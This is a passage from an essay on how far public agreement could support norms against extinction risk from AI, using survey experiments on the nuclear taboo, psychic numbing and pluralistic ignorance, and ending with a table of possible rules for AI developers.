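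A supporter of the norm can answer that the norm does not need the intuition as evidence. The case for preventing extinction could rest on the number of people who would die, which does not depend on anyone's feelings about permanence. The shared intuition would instead help politically, because governments find it easier to keep rules that their citizens already accept. This is a good answer for extinction, where the independent case is strong, but it is less convincing for permanent losses that are bad mainly because people feel them to be.

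Biases can also make people care too little. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, a set of American survey experiments from 2026, describes psychic numbing, in which people's feelings grow more slowly than the number of victims. Likewise, in prospect theory, each additional death counts for less than the one before. If concern grew with the square root of the death toll, for example, eight billion deaths would feel only about nine times as bad as 100 million, although 80 times as many people would have died. Such numbing would help explain why so few people share Parfit's view of extinction.

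Anyone who wants to correct people's intuitions for bias therefore has to correct for both status quo bias, which may make people less willing to accept risk from new technology, and psychic numbing, which may make them more willing. No study has measured which correction would be larger.

### Nuclear weapons and the price of a norm

People can agree with a principle in a survey without giving anything up, and the seven-country survey found a gap between approving of a principle and being persuaded by it as an argument for a policy. Schwartz (2024), in *When Foreign Countries Push the Button*, argues that researchers can judge the strength of a norm only when it conflicts with something else people value. Nuclear weapons are the best-studied example. No country has used one in war since 1945, and some scholars believe there is a nuclear taboo, meaning that people find using them too abhorrent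 even to consider.

In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino (2017) tested the taboo by recreating President Truman's 1945 choice in an imaginary war with Iran. According to The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* (2017), participants read a news story in which Iran attacked an American aircraft carrier and killed 2,403 people, the death toll at Pearl Harbor. The United States invaded, and the war reached a stalemate after 10,000 American soldiers had died. The president could continue the invasion and lose 20,000 more soldiers, or deliberately bomb civilians in the city of Mashhad to force a surrender. The type of attack on Mashhad varied between participants.

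| Attack on the city | Preferred it to continuing the invasion |
|---|---|
| Conventional bombing that kills 100,000 civilians | 67% |
| Nuclear strike that kills 100,000 civilians | 55.6% |
| Nuclear strike that kills 2 million civilians | 47.7% |

About 59% of respondents said they would support the president if he ordered either nuclear strike anyway. Respondents were somewhat averse to using a nuclear weapon, since support fell by about 11 percentage points when only the type of weapon changed. But support would have been close to zero if they had considered nuclear use absolutely prohibited. Making the strike 20 times as deadly reduced support by only another eight points.

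Ordinary polls had suggested a stronger norm. Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (2017) reports that in August 1945, 85% of Americans approved of the atomic bombings, but in 2015 only 46% thought they had been the right thing to do. Those polls asked people to judge an old decision against a country that is now an ally, and did not mention American soldiers who might die.

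*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports a study in which 2,957 Americans read versions of the same scenario in autumn 2024, with different numbers of soldiers at risk. When the scenario mentioned no military deaths, 13.8% preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians. That share rose to 50% when 40,000 soldiers were at risk. Between the same two conditions, support for a strike that would kill two million rose from 14.8% to 35.9%. More than a fifth of participants would use a nuclear weapon to save just 100 soldiers. Even with 40,000 soldiers at risk, however, half refused the smaller strike and nearly two-thirds refused the larger one.

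The researchers also found that a worse alternative can make a terrible option more acceptable. Among participants who saw only the strike that would kill two million, 27.6% supported it. When the researchers added the smaller strike as an option, support for using a nuclear weapon rose to 40%. Some of these people may have been willing to accept the smaller death toll but not the larger one, even without the comparison. But only 31.6% of the participants who started with the smaller strike supported it, so this does not easily explain the 40%. A company could weaken a norm on AI in a similar way by presenting its own 1% risk of extinction alongside a rival's 10%.

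### Evidence from other countries

Americans are not unusual in their willingness to support nuclear strikes. In *Kettles of Hawks* (2022), Dill, Sagan and Valentino surveyed people in the United States, Britain, France and Israel. Israelis were the most willing to use nuclear weapons and the British the least. In all four countries, a majority or near majority would support a nuclear strike if it worked better than conventional weapons, though support fell when more civilians would die.

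Schwartz ran three experiments in the United States and one in India. In the scenario he used in both countries, a nuclear strike destroys an Islamic State laboratory that was building an atomic weapon, and unintentionally kills 1,000 civilians. Participants judged the strike about equally acceptable whether their own country or a friendly one had carried it out, and less acceptable if the attacker was neither. Americans showed the same difference when he asked them about conventional strikes, so it doesn't seem specific to nuclear weapons. Still, it is a bad sign for a norm if people excuse their friends for breaking it. Citizens who would condemn a rival's dangerous AI project might tolerate an ally's.

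Other experiments have found more restraint. In *Too brutal for war*, Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026) asked 1,046 Americans to compare pairs of possible strikes on a Chinese or Russian weapons factory. The researchers randomly varied the weapon, the chance of success and whether "some", "many" or "a massive amount" of people would die. Casualties mattered most, but nuclear weapons were the least popular of six weapon types even when the other features were the same. When a nuclear strike had a 95% chance of success and a non-nuclear one 65%, participants chose the non-nuclear strike 76% of the time.

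This contradicts Sagan and Valentino less than it seems to. Allison and colleagues offered many alternatives to nuclear weapons, and refusing to use a nuclear weapon meant a lower chance of destroying a factory, whereas in Sagan and Valentino's scenario it meant losing 20,000 soldiers. China and Russia could also retaliate, unlike Iran in the earlier scenario. Together, the experiments suggest that people have a real aversion to nuclear weapons but will set it aside if the alternative is bad enough.

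Evidence from Russia fits this account. In a representative survey of 1,600 Russians described in Arms Control Association's *What the Russian Public Thinks About the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, 71% opposed a limited nuclear strike on a NATO base in Poland even if the Russian army would otherwise be defeated. NATO, however, has nuclear weapons. Peace Research Center Prague's *Hope the Russians Love Their Children Too* reports that Russian opinion on nuclear use against NATO stayed stable after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

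Russian opinion on using nuclear weapons against Ukraine, which has none, has changed more. According to Russia Matters' *More Russians Oppose Use of Nukes Against Ukraine* (2026), the share of Russians who thought it could be justified fell from 39% in November 2024 to 24% in June 2025, then rose to 29% a year later.

### How a norm can last when the public would break it

The world has gone more than 80 years without a nuclear attack. Large numbers of people would apparently support one under some conditions, so public horror cannot be the only reason. Leaders may have their own scruples or fear retaliation, and few have faced a choice as stark as the one in the Iran scenario. Schwartz notes that people who believe in the taboo cite Vietnam, where the United States did not use nuclear weapons against an enemy that had none.

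Public opinion still seems to matter to the people who would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (Peace Research Center Prague, 2025) reports an experiment in which British members of parliament and British and American government employees were more willing to endorse nuclear first use against a country without nuclear weapons if the public supported it. A public that changes its mind in a crisis could therefore weaken a norm it had supported in peacetime.

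Sagan and Valentino later tested arguments against nuclear use and found that counterarguments cancelled most of their effect. The exception was a warning that an American strike would set a precedent and encourage others to use nuclear weapons against America or its allies, which still reduced support, according to *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, an article from CISAC, their research centre at Stanford. People can accept this reason for restraint whatever their religion or moral theory, which makes it a good candidate for an overlapping consensus. A similar warning about AI would be that a country running dangerous projects gives its rivals an excuse to do the same.

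The comparison between nuclear weapons and AI is limited because people would have different reasons to break the norm. In the Iran scenario, the strike killed foreigners and saved Americans, so loyalty to one's own side was a reason to break it. Extinction would kill one's own side too. Most people would instead be tempted by a large benefit that carried a small chance of disaster. Baron and Leshner's imaginary regulators faced that kind of choice and often accepted the risk when it was small enough. Loyalty would matter again in a race, because people might accept a risk to everyone rather than let a rival build the technology first.

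### What people believe about one another

People willing to accept the sacrifices a norm requires may still not support it openly if they think they are in the minority. Suppose 60% of a country's citizens favour a limit on AI, but each will speak up only if they believe at least half of the others agree. If they all guess that only 40% agree, nobody speaks, and the silence seems to confirm the guess. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance.

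*Americans Underestimate National Levels of Concern for Future Generations*, by Law, Young and Syropoulos, reports two online surveys of about 500 Americans each. One group considered the next 50 generations, of 25 years each, and indicated how far ahead people still deserved any moral concern. They also said how many generations society and the government should keep in mind when making decisions. The other group guessed how the average American would answer.

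| Question | Average answer | Average guess about other Americans |
|---|---|---|
| When moral concern for future people runs out | 28 generations | 21 generations |
| How many generations society should consider | 17 generations | 13 generations |
| How many generations the government should consider | 16 generations | 13 generations |

On the first question, people thought that others' concern ended about 175 years sooner than the average answer implied. Law and Syropoulos suggested in The Conversation in 2026 that people who support safeguards on risky technologies may stay quiet because they assume most others don't care about the long term.

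The gaps are statistically reliable but modest, at between a quarter and a third of a standard deviation, partly because people's own answers varied so much. On the first question, the standard deviation was 21 generations, close to the largest possible on a scale of this length, so many people must have answered near one end or the other, and few near the average of 28. Some participants may have pictured a typical person rather than calculated an average, in which case a low guess need not be a mistake.

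The surveys also did not test whether telling people the true figures would lead them to act. They covered what Americans believe about other Americans, whereas a treaty would depend on what Americans believe about the Chinese and what the Chinese believe about Americans. Governments, like neighbours, can be wrong about each other's willingness to accept limits.

### How much agreement a norm would need

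Some rules need more agreement than others. The weakest only require people to consider permanent losses. As Sunstein explains, the American National Environmental Policy Act requires government agencies to discuss "any irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources" that a project would involve, but does not forbid the project. The table lists rules that apply the same idea to AI, along with some stricter ones.

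| Rule for AI developers | What people would have to agree on | What could undo the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose any risk of permanent catastrophe | Such risks deserve separate attention | Little, because disclosure forbids nothing |
| Wait until independent tests are complete | The information is worth the delay | A long delay, or a rival who does not wait |
| Keep the chance of extinction below a fixed limit | The limit, and who estimates the risk | Conflicting estimates for the same project |
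| Take no chance of extinction at all | No benefit could justify the risk | A large enough benefit or a small enough risk |

Option value is enough to justify waiting for tests. Only the last rule requires a protected value. That rule may be impossible to follow literally, because almost any action has a tiny chance of contributing to a disaster.

A fixed limit looks like the most demanding rule that people could realistically keep, and it would require a kind of agreement that surveys have rarely measured. The median American would make preventing extinction society's top priority if its chance reached 30%, but that figure is not a limit on the risk they would allow. To find such a limit, pollsters would need to ask for the highest risk people would allow in exchange for a benefit such as a cure for cancer, then raise the benefit to see whether the answer changes. They would also need to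 ask how people think others in their own country and in rival countries would answer.

The rule would not need unanimous support. A treaty could survive even though a few people call extinction good, just as laws against theft survive even though some people steal. Support matters most in the few countries able to build the most advanced systems, and among the officials and developers who would have to turn down a profitable or strategically useful project. Compliance, however, would have to be almost complete. Countries could restore the norm against nuclear weapons after one violation, but if a single developer caused human extinction, nobody would be left to restore the rule.
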